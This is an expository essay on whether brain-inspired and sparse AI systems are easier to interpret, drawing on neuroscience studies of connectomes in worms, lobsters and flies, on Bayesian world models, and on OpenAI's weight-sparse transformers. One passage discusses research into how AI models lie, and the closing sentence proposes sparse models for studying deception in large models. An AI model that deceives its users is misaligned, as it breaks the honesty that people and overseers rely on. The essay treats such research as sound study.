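Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, is more pessimistic about ordinary networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times the number of transistors in the chip. Seol thinks researchers studied the chip without a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that they repeat this mistake when they lay "correlation maps" over language models. Seol's examples include activation patching, the copying method that Nainani and Dikmen used. This criticism is partly unfair, because patching changes the network and measures the effect. But the lesions to the chip were interventions too, and they still misleadingly suggested that some transistors were specific to Donkey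 Kong.

Seol proposes building AI from structurally different modules, such as a visual pathway, a memory and a gate modelled on the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help select actions), and giving each a job before training. This would supply part of the missing documentation, but it has limits. AlKhamissi and colleagues named their model's experts after brain networks, yet removing the language expert also damaged the model's performance in mathematics.

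### Asking questions at several levels

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose organising the work around three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. They use a cash register as an example:

- The computational level is what the system does and why. A cash register adds prices.
- The algorithmic level is how it represents information and what steps it follows. It might add decimal digits from right to left and carry when a sum reaches ten.
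- The implementation level is what physically carries out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

Each level narrows the possibilities at the others. Someone who knows that a machine adds decimal numbers can look for the mechanism that carries digits, and someone who finds only gears with ten teeth can rule out binary. Most of the tests on the 6502 started at the lowest level, without guidance from the levels above.

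He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for a model and what purpose it serves. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and combines it with other information to choose an answer. At the implementation level, they would look for the parts of the model that carry out these steps. He and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational one. If so, researchers could find neurons that are active when a model lies without knowing whether those neurons represent the truth, the intention to deceive or a fictional setting.

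Researchers can use the framework to decide what to ask, but not to find the answers. Jonas and Kording also had Marr's levels in mind, and their methods still did not get them from the transistors to the algorithm. If they had followed the advice of He and colleagues, they could have started by working out from the games' behaviour that the chip must store and add numbers, then designed experiments to find where it does so.

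Marr's levels also help explain why different kinds of resemblance to the brain affect readability so differently. Spikes, worm-like wiring and liquid dynamics belong mainly to the implementation level, so copying them does not show what a system computes or by what steps. Explicit world models belong mainly to the two higher levels, where engineers' descriptions of a chip are most useful. Energy limits and nonnegative firing are a partial exception, because they belong to the implementation level but can make the algorithm's variables easier to find by studying the implementation.

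## What complete wiring maps have and have not explained

A small nervous system can be hard to understand even after its wiring has been completely mapped. The worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring inspired the NCPs, has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, in 1986. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

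### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

A connectome shows where one neuron can signal to another, but often not how strongly, or whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron in the head of an immobilised worm and recorded how the others responded.

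Researchers tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the tested pairs (6%), stimulating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass, but in a large fraction of them, the second neuron reliably failed to respond.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The simulation's predictions were less accurate than assuming that every pair gave the average response (R² below zero). Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

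One reason is that neurons also communicate outside the wiring. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should not have responded. In mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, those responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that signalled in normal worms but not in the mutants, and so may communicate entirely outside the wiring.

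Even in the mutants, the wiring predicted the responses poorly, so neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch. Some of it may come from the simulation's assumptions or from the worms themselves. The genetic changes slowed their free crawling to 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

### Adding recordings to the map

A later model of the worm, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, did much better. The model used the map only to determine which neurons are connected, and learned the strengths of those connections from recordings of stimulated worms. Its accuracy in predicting responses in new worms was 92% of the reproducibility of those responses. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the connectome did not help.

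Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the evidence for signals outside the wiring. A fitted connection strength can absorb the effect of a neuropeptide if a wired route also links the two neurons. Either way, the map was useful only when combined with recordings of activity.

The equation in Morrison and Young (2025), *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, makes this division of labour explicit. It describes 15 neurons that help the worm switch between crawling forward and reversing:

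τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σ Wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σ Aᵢⱼ max(xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and fᵢ is how it would behave alone. W holds the strengths of the electrical connections, which the connectome supplies, and A holds those of the chemical connections. The connectome shows which entries of A are zero, but Morrison and Young had to estimate the others, including their signs, from 22 recordings. They also took the activity of 112 other neurons from recordings instead of modelling it. The model switched between forward and reverse in much the same irregular way as real worms.

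Other models cover more of the animal. BAAIWorm connects a detailed simulated nervous system to a simulated body, which crawls towards a target. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes neural networks that were trained on recordings of 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. It estimates that this approach would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to make reliable long-range predictions.

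The exact simulation of the chip showed that predicting what a system does is not enough to explain it. Similarly, correctly predicting which neurons respond to RID does not by itself reveal what RID is for. Its function may also change from moment to moment. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that some of the worm's neurons change which behaviour they encode depending on the animal's state.

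### One rhythm from many circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Biologists know the connections and the basic mechanism. One type, the pacemaker, bursts by itself and inhibits the other two, LP and PY. These fire when the inhibition wears off, and LP usually recovers first.

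Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. They built a model with one neuron of each type and seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each connection one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. Then they simulated every combination:

| Requirement | Circuits that met it |
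|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 |
| All 15 features of the rhythm within the range typical of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 |
| All 15 features also within 10% of those of one chosen circuit | 633 |

The 452,516 circuits with a normal rhythm included all 150 combinations of neurons. Even among the 633 whose rhythms were nearly indistinguishable, most connections could have any strength from zero to the maximum.

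A simpler case shows why this prevents anyone from inferring mechanism from behaviour. Suppose a neuron's response is the strength of its input connection multiplied by its own excitability. A strength of 2 and an excitability of 6 give a response of 12, and so do a strength of 3 and an excitability of 4. Measuring the response more precisely cannot distinguish these two possibilities. An intervention such as a drug that lowers the strength by 1 can distinguish them, because the response falls to 6 in the first case and 8 in the second.

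Real animals differ in this way. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that ion channels, which control a neuron's electrical behaviour, vary two- to sixfold between animals in a single type of neuron in this circuit, although the rhythm is almost the same. Heating or cooling the circuit exposes the differences, because the rhythm breaks down at different temperatures in different animals.

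Sometimes activity alone reveals the wiring. *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity* recovered the pattern of connections among the three types of pyloric neuron from their spikes, including which connection is weak. Slight variation in real spikes from one cycle to the next probably helped, because it gives information that averages such as burst length leave out. But the method recovered the relative strengths of the connections, not each neuron's full settings.

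The circuit can still be understood despite this variation. Prinz and colleagues found that the connection from LP to PY was almost always weak in circuits with a normal rhythm, and that the pacemaker largely determined the rhythm's speed. People can therefore explain the order of the bursts without knowing a particular lobster's settings, though they cannot infer those settings from the rhythm.

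Someone studying an AI system avoids this obstacle because they can read the settings directly, but their explanation may apply only to that network. Two NCPs could steer a car equally well with their neurons doing different jobs, just as Liu and colleagues' networks for modular addition developed different layouts. Even wiring varies between animals. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* found that over half of the neuron-to-neuron connections in the fruit fly's connectome, mostly weak ones, were not reproducible across brains.

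### The fly's compass

Researchers have explained the fly's sense of direction much more fully. The fly's brain contains a ring of neurons, and a single "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. The bump persists in the dark, so it is not just a response to what the fly sees.

Theorists had proposed such a circuit in the 1990s to explain cells in rats that track the direction of the head. In a ring attractor, nearby neurons excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another, so that activity in one place sustains itself. A simple version has eight neurons, each standing for a direction θ, with directions 45° apart. The activity r of each neuron depends on the others:

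rᵢ = ½ max(0, Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ)

When the fly faces 0°, the neuron for 0° has an activity of 1, its two neighbours have 0.71, and the other five have 0. The neuron for 0° receives 1 from itself and 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 from each neighbour, for a total of 2, which is halved to 1. Each neighbour receives 1.41, which is halved to 0.71. The remaining neurons receive zero or less and stay at 0. The bump of activity therefore reproduces itself, and by symmetry the same is true for any other direction. The network can maintain a heading without any input, and extra input to one side can move the bump when the fly turns.

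The theory also predicts that the ring should support only one bump, since distant neurons inhibit one another. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and others tested this by using light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there, and the old one disappeared. Wiring maps later showed broadly the kind of connections the theory requires.

This circuit was unusually well suited to study. Researchers knew what it was for, it tracked one angle, and they had a theory to test before they had the map. The neurons are even arranged in a ring. However, the direction that each position of the bump represents differs between flies, so researchers still have to work it out by comparing the bump with the fly's movements.

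### Dopamine and unexpected rewards

Another success did not need a wiring map. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and others recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice after a signal such as a light. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the light appeared instead, and if the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

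This matched a quantity from temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists had already developed for learning from rewards:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the total future reward the learner expects in a given situation, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The prediction error, δ, is how much better things have turned out than expected. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, δ is 1 when an untrained monkey receives juice. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, δ is 1 at the light, because the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. δ is then 0 if the juice arrives as expected and −1 if it doesn't.

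The theory explains what many dopamine neurons signal and why such a signal would be useful to a brain, but not how the circuit computes V or does the subtraction. In Marr's terms, it explains a lot at the top two levels but little about implementation, the level that connectomes describe.

### Predicting the fly's vision

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined a detailed map of the fly's visual system with a theory of its task. They built a network with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, arranged as in the fly. They did not know how strong each synapse was or how quickly each neuron responded, but by assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike, they reduced the number of unknown quantities to 734. They then trained the network to detect motion in film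 clips, without using any recordings from flies.

The researchers trained 50 such networks and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten best networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion.

The model explains how these neurons work. A T4c neuron prefers bright edges moving upwards. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its small patch of the view and slower inhibition from just above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Biologists had suggested since the 1950s that motion detectors compare signals with different delays from neighbouring points, so they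 knew what kind of mechanism to look for.

Predicting neural activity accurately required both the map and the task. Networks with the correct wiring and random values for the unknown quantities predicted the responses to brightness, but not the detectors' preferred direction of motion. Networks trained on the task with only the connections between cell types, rather than between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

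Even with both, the mechanism was not always unique. The 50 networks fell into three groups according to what T4c did:

| Response of T4c | Average error in detecting motion |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The differences in error are small, so this is a milder form of the problem that Prinz and colleagues found. It was also easier to solve, because in the networks where T4c preferred the wrong direction, two of its input neurons, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their responses to light and dark. One measurement of T4c in a real fly was therefore enough to determine how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

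Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether sparse wiring helps, using artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They gave a second network the first one's wiring but not its connection strengths, trained it on the same task, and compared the two networks' neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network also had estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every wiring density. Sparse wiring therefore helps most when the strengths are unknown. An engineer with an NCP already knows them, so this result is no reason to expect sparse AI systems to be easier to interpret.

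The model covers only motion detection, one of several functions of this part of the brain, and it leaves out neuropeptides and electrical synapses. Simulations now extend to the fly's brain and nerve cord, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). *Connectomes*, a review of the field, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain, because the modeller must assume the signs and strengths of connections and usually represents only one state of the animal.

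### How many neurons does someone need to record?

A theory is starting to explain when a wiring map is enough to reconstruct a circuit's activity. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a "teacher" network, which represented the brain, and a "student" network, which represented a scientist's model. The student had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how easily they become active. The researchers trained the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

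Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a model given the connectome and recordings from only a few neurons predicted the activity of the others much better than chance. Without the connectome, the model failed. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, which is roughly how many independent quantities describe it, and not on the network's size. They tested the idea on two networks based on real wiring, one from the movement system of fly larvae and the other from the adult fly's compass.

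The toy compass's activity has only two dimensions, the position and the height of the bump. If two neighbouring neurons have activities of 1 and 0.71, a person who knows the equation can work out the other six. Two readings would also be enough for a ring of 800 neurons, but a network of eight neurons that all varied independently would require eight. A small circuit can therefore be harder to reconstruct than a much larger one if its activity has more dimensions.

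This helps explain why the worm has been so hard to understand despite its small size. The fly's compass tracks one angle, and its motion detectors perform a task that engineers can specify and train a network to do. Nobody has an equally clear account of what most of the worm's interneurons compute. Like grid cells, the compass and motion detectors may be famous partly because they are simple. Still, the contrast with the worm suggests that an artificial network with a well-understood task and few independent variables will be easier to explain than one that only has few neurons.

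### Sparse autoencoders for brains

Neuroscientists who lack a theory in advance can now borrow tools similar to those used on language models. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a type of sparse autoencoder called DUNL, which separates the overlapping signals in a neuron's activity. It represents the expected activity y at time t as:

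y(t) = Σₖ Σₛ xₖ(s) hₖ(t − s)

Each hₖ is a kernel, the typical shape of one kind of response. Each xₖ(s) is the size of a response of that kind starting at time s, and most of these sizes are zero. The network learns the kernels and the sizes from the recordings.

Suppose a dopamine neuron has an early response to how noticeable an event is, with the shape 1, 0.5, 0 over three moments, and a later response to how good it is, with the shape 0, 0.5, 1. A loud but unpleasant event might scale the early response by 2 and the later one by −1, so the neuron's activity relative to its normal rate would be 2, 0.5, −1. A milder, neutral event that scaled them by 1 and 0 would produce 1, 0.5, 0. Both total 1.5, so a researcher who only counted spikes across the three moments would miss the difference.

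DUNL separated the responses of real dopamine neurons into salience (how noticeable something is) and value, which refines the account that these neurons signal only prediction errors. Ba and others also used it to detect when a whisker was touched, based on activity in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and to find distinct types of response to smells. It works on single neurons and single trials, so researchers don't have to average away the variation between them.

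People still have to name the components that DUNL finds, and Ba asks whether these are "really the ground-truth components". This is harder to check in an animal than in a language model, because neuroscientists cannot return an animal's whole brain to the same state and try again.

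## Whether small size and explicit structure survive scaling

The brain-inspired AI systems that people can interpret are mostly small. If someone could understand one parameter per minute, working day and night, the driving NCP's 253 synapses would take about four hours, counting each as one parameter. The largest version of AXIOM, with 1.6 million parameters, would take about three years, and a model with a billion parameters would take about 1,900 years.

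These estimates are too low because they ignore how parameters interact. Considering every pair of synapses in the NCP would take another 22 days at the same rate, and considering every pair of AXIOM's parameters would take 2.4 million years. Nobody can understand a large system by reading all of it, so people have to rely on summaries, such as a neuron's label or a description of what a module does. An AI system could write the summaries quickly, but people would still have to check them and could check only a sample.

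A large system loses the advantage of being small, but it could still have parts that are easy to summarise correctly. Builders of brain-inspired AI might hope to achieve this by keeping the liquid design or using an explicit model of the world.

### What remains of the liquid design

Liquid AI now builds language models. Its LFM2.5 family ranges from 230 million to 24 billion parameters, according to the company's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026). Reading every parameter of the smallest model, at one minute each, would take about 438 years.

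These models contain little of the original design. LFM2.5 largely keeps the architecture of the previous family, LFM2, and Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company chose it. An automated search compared candidates on answer quality, speed and memory use, with phones and laptops as the target devices. The candidates included the CfC and another liquid design, Liquid-S4, but the search repeatedly favoured a simpler combination of gated short convolutions and a few layers of attention.

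A gated short convolution takes the list of numbers that represents a token, h, and computes:

(B, C, v) = Linear₁(h)

output = Linear₂(C × Conv(B × v))

The first step produces three new lists, B, C and v. B and C are gates, which scale individual numbers up or down. B scales the numbers in v, Conv blends each result with the corresponding ones from the two previous tokens, and C scales the blend. Suppose one number in v is 1, 2 and 4 at three successive tokens, and its gates in B are 1, 0 and 0.5. The gated values are 1, 0 and 2. If Conv weights them by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the blend is 1.2, and a gate of 0.5 in C reduces it to 0.6.

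The gates depend on the input, as a liquid neuron's speed does. But the block has no time constants, does not run in continuous time and looks back only two tokens. It doesn't have a worm's sparse wiring either. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the first step of a single block has about 12.6 million weights, roughly 50,000 times the number of synapses in the driving NCP. Liquid AI says its work "draws inspiration from" liquid networks, which is a fair description.

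The newest generation is closer to an ordinary transformer. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that uses attention in 11 of its 24 layers, compared with 6 of 16 in the earlier model with 1.2 billion parameters.

There seems to be little interpretability research on any of these models. Aquinlabs' *LFM2.5-230M SAEs (layers 0–13)* offers sparse autoencoders for all 14 layers of the smallest LFM2.5 model, but reports no results about what their features mean.

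Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, studied RecurrentGemma and Jamba, two other hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. When they switched off attention, the models' accuracy at retrieving information from earlier in a text fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval. If Liquid AI's models also rely on attention for retrieval, researchers would know to look for this ability in the attention layers.

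The division is less clear in the hybrids that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines. Standard attention retrieves information, but layers with a form of attention that needs less compute help determine what it retrieves. Larger models spread that second computation over several blocks, so knowing where it happens in a small model may not help much with a large one.

### A world-model without names

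Explicit models seem more likely to stay readable as they grow, since a thousand named variables are easier to read than a thousand unnamed ones. John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that this advantage comes mostly from the names rather than the explicit structure.

His example is a Bayesian network, a probability model that specifies how each variable depends on its direct causes. Rain or a sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and both depend on the season. Suppose that on a summer day the probability of rain is 0.2, the probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.5, and the pavement is wet whenever at least one of these happens. Then:

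P(wet) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

P(rain | wet) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

If someone sees a wet pavement and then learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls from 0.33 back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

As with the door robot's states, replacing the names with random strings changes none of these numbers. With different probabilities, the same network could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth argues that interpretability is the task of connecting a model's variables to things in the world, and that the mathematics of a Bayesian network doesn't do this. A variable labeled "tree" may fail to track trees, and so may a neuron with that label.

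The problem is worse when a program learns the variables itself. Suppose it receives only records of rain and wet pavements, and has to infer what else makes the pavement wet. The sprinkler runs on 40% of days and a street-cleaning lorry passes on another 10%, whatever the weather. The program needs only one hidden variable, H, to cover both, and H is on half the time. Someone who compares H with the sprinkler on days without rain will find that they agree 90% of the time, and might reasonably name it "sprinkler". But if the owner then disconnects the sprinkler, the pavement will still be wet on one in ten of those days, when someone relying on the name would expect it to be dry.

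H is a good variable for predicting wet pavements, but it does not match any single human concept. A person could find this out by watching the street for a few weeks. Checking a million learned variables would take nearly two years, even at one minute each. Many would also represent causes of other hidden variables, so the person would have nothing visible to compare them with.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this problem in brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work). Programmers could not write down every fact about the world, such as that tyres are usually black, so they would write a learning algorithm that builds a world-model from data, as Byrnes thinks much of the human brain does. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he describes the result as "billions of unlabeled nodes and connections inferred from data".

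This would also make the system's goals harder to read. The door robot's preferences are clear because they concern a named sensor reading, "open". A preference for customers to be safe would have to refer to whatever learned variable represents their safety. If that variable is like H, it may match what people mean by "safe" in familiar situations but differ in others. Keeping preferences in a separate table helps only if people can tell what its variables represent.

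Byrnes still thinks Wentworth's title is too strong, because a probabilistic model may need far fewer parameters than a neural network for the same task. A model with five parameters would obviously be easier to read than one with 5,000, but people could read neither a model with a trillion parameters nor one with a quadrillion. At one minute per parameter, the first two would take five minutes and three and a half days, and the other two would take 1.9 million and 1.9 billion years.

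Another commenter defends Bayesian networks on different grounds. If researchers found that a neural network was using a known method of inference on a large Bayesian network, they would count it as major progress, even if they could not name the variables. Someone who builds the Bayesian network directly has that knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepts this. The argument is sound, but the knowledge is about how the system reasons, not what it reasons about. In the pavement example, a reader could know exactly how the program updates H and still be wrong about the lorry.

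A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, in which people write probability models as computer programs, is more optimistic. The commenter argues that programs that learn can stay readable if people choose the building blocks, and that some very large models, such as the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator, are both useful and understandable in parts. But people wrote those models and could name the parts as they went. AXIOM, which learned from images, kept reliable names only for the variables its designers had fixed. Byrnes accepts that a program for recognising handwritten characters can learn a readable model. He doubts the same would hold for a model covering everything from tyres to etiquette to mathematical intuition, which might be a billion times more complicated.

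### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

A broader argument is that large AI systems are hard to interpret mainly because of what they have learned, not what they are built from. Image networks develop detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces because pictures contain these things. Text can be about anything, including things that don't or couldn't exist. Any system that predicts text as well as a transformer must have learned roughly as much, so it should be about as hard to interpret, whether it consists of matrices, probability tables or artificial spiking neurons.

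In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth asks whether writing a short, elegant program for intelligence would make AI safe. Wyeth thinks such a program is probably possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth presents this as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

Part of the support comes from a theorem by Shane Legg. He proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A sequence's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

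A simple predictor must fail on some fairly simple sequences. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 at first and then guesses that the last digit will repeat is wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Anyone can defeat any other predictor in the same way, by running it and always writing down the opposite of its next guess. The resulting sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor.

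The theorem implies that a system with very broad abilities will contain a lot to interpret, but not that each part will be hard to understand. An encyclopedia is long because it covers many facts, but people can still read any article in it.

Wyeth also notes that a perfectly compressed file looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. For example, "ABABABAB" can be shortened to "AB four times". But trained networks are not perfectly compressed. Cammarata estimates that most neurons in one language model have a single main function, which would be surprising if learning made networks resemble noise.

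The essay's narrower claim, that a readable learning algorithm does not guarantee a readable result, is more convincing. The fairly simple algorithm for training transformers produces complicated language models. A short algorithm also does not make it easy to tell what goal the finished system pursues. Wyeth still expects that a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to much safer algorithms, partly because designers could choose more wisely what the system should optimise.

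One reply to the argument about subject matter is that interpretability research already assumes the network has a simpler description. If it does, engineers might be able to build the simpler version directly. For instance, they could write a chatbot with a readable list of facts and edit one line to say that penguins live in Canada instead of Antarctica. The chatbot would then include penguins in its poems about Canada rather than those about Antarctica.

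However, a readable version could exist without anyone being able to find it. Any ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, but the tree may be enormous, and a program that builds trees directly from the data might never find it. Defenders of the direct approach respond that training finds its solution by blind search, so people who understood the problem should be able to find one in fewer steps.

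For decades, chess programs worked well with hand-written rules for evaluating positions, but neural networks eventually replaced those rules. Nobody has built a comparable program for language by hand. This doesn't prove that it is impossible, but training has so far worked better than hand-writing rules wherever both have been tried on broad tasks.

Neither side of this debate measures how much of the difficulty of interpreting a network comes from the subject matter it learns. To measure this, researchers would have to train networks with different structures on the same data, match their performance and compare how easy they are to interpret.

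### Sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made nearly this comparison, without using biology, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections.

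They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, holding every deleted part at its average activity. At the same overall accuracy in predicting code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model. Deleting a circuit from the sparse model and leaving the rest intact severely harmed the model's performance on that task.

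Both models covered the same domain with the same accuracy, so the difference must come from how the networks were organised. The domain argument is therefore at most partly right. Smaller circuits are not necessarily better understood, but the researchers also worked out three of them by hand.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

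The circuit for closing lists led to a correct prediction that the model can fail to close nested lists when the input is long. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. Two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one.

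Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the lists did cause it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

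Human effort is another limit. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to explain, even though the team had chosen tasks that looked simple. At that rate, explaining 1,000 behaviours would take one researcher almost three years. The researchers also knew which task each circuit performed. The parts of the circuit for quotation marks had only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have found it without knowing the task. The main parts of the circuit for lists had 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace it without examples of the task.

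*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested whether single weights have explanations, using one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations, far more than in the dense ones. The study supports the original finding but does not extend it to much larger models.

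Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training sparse models on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, so that people could study those behaviours in a large model without making the whole model sparse.
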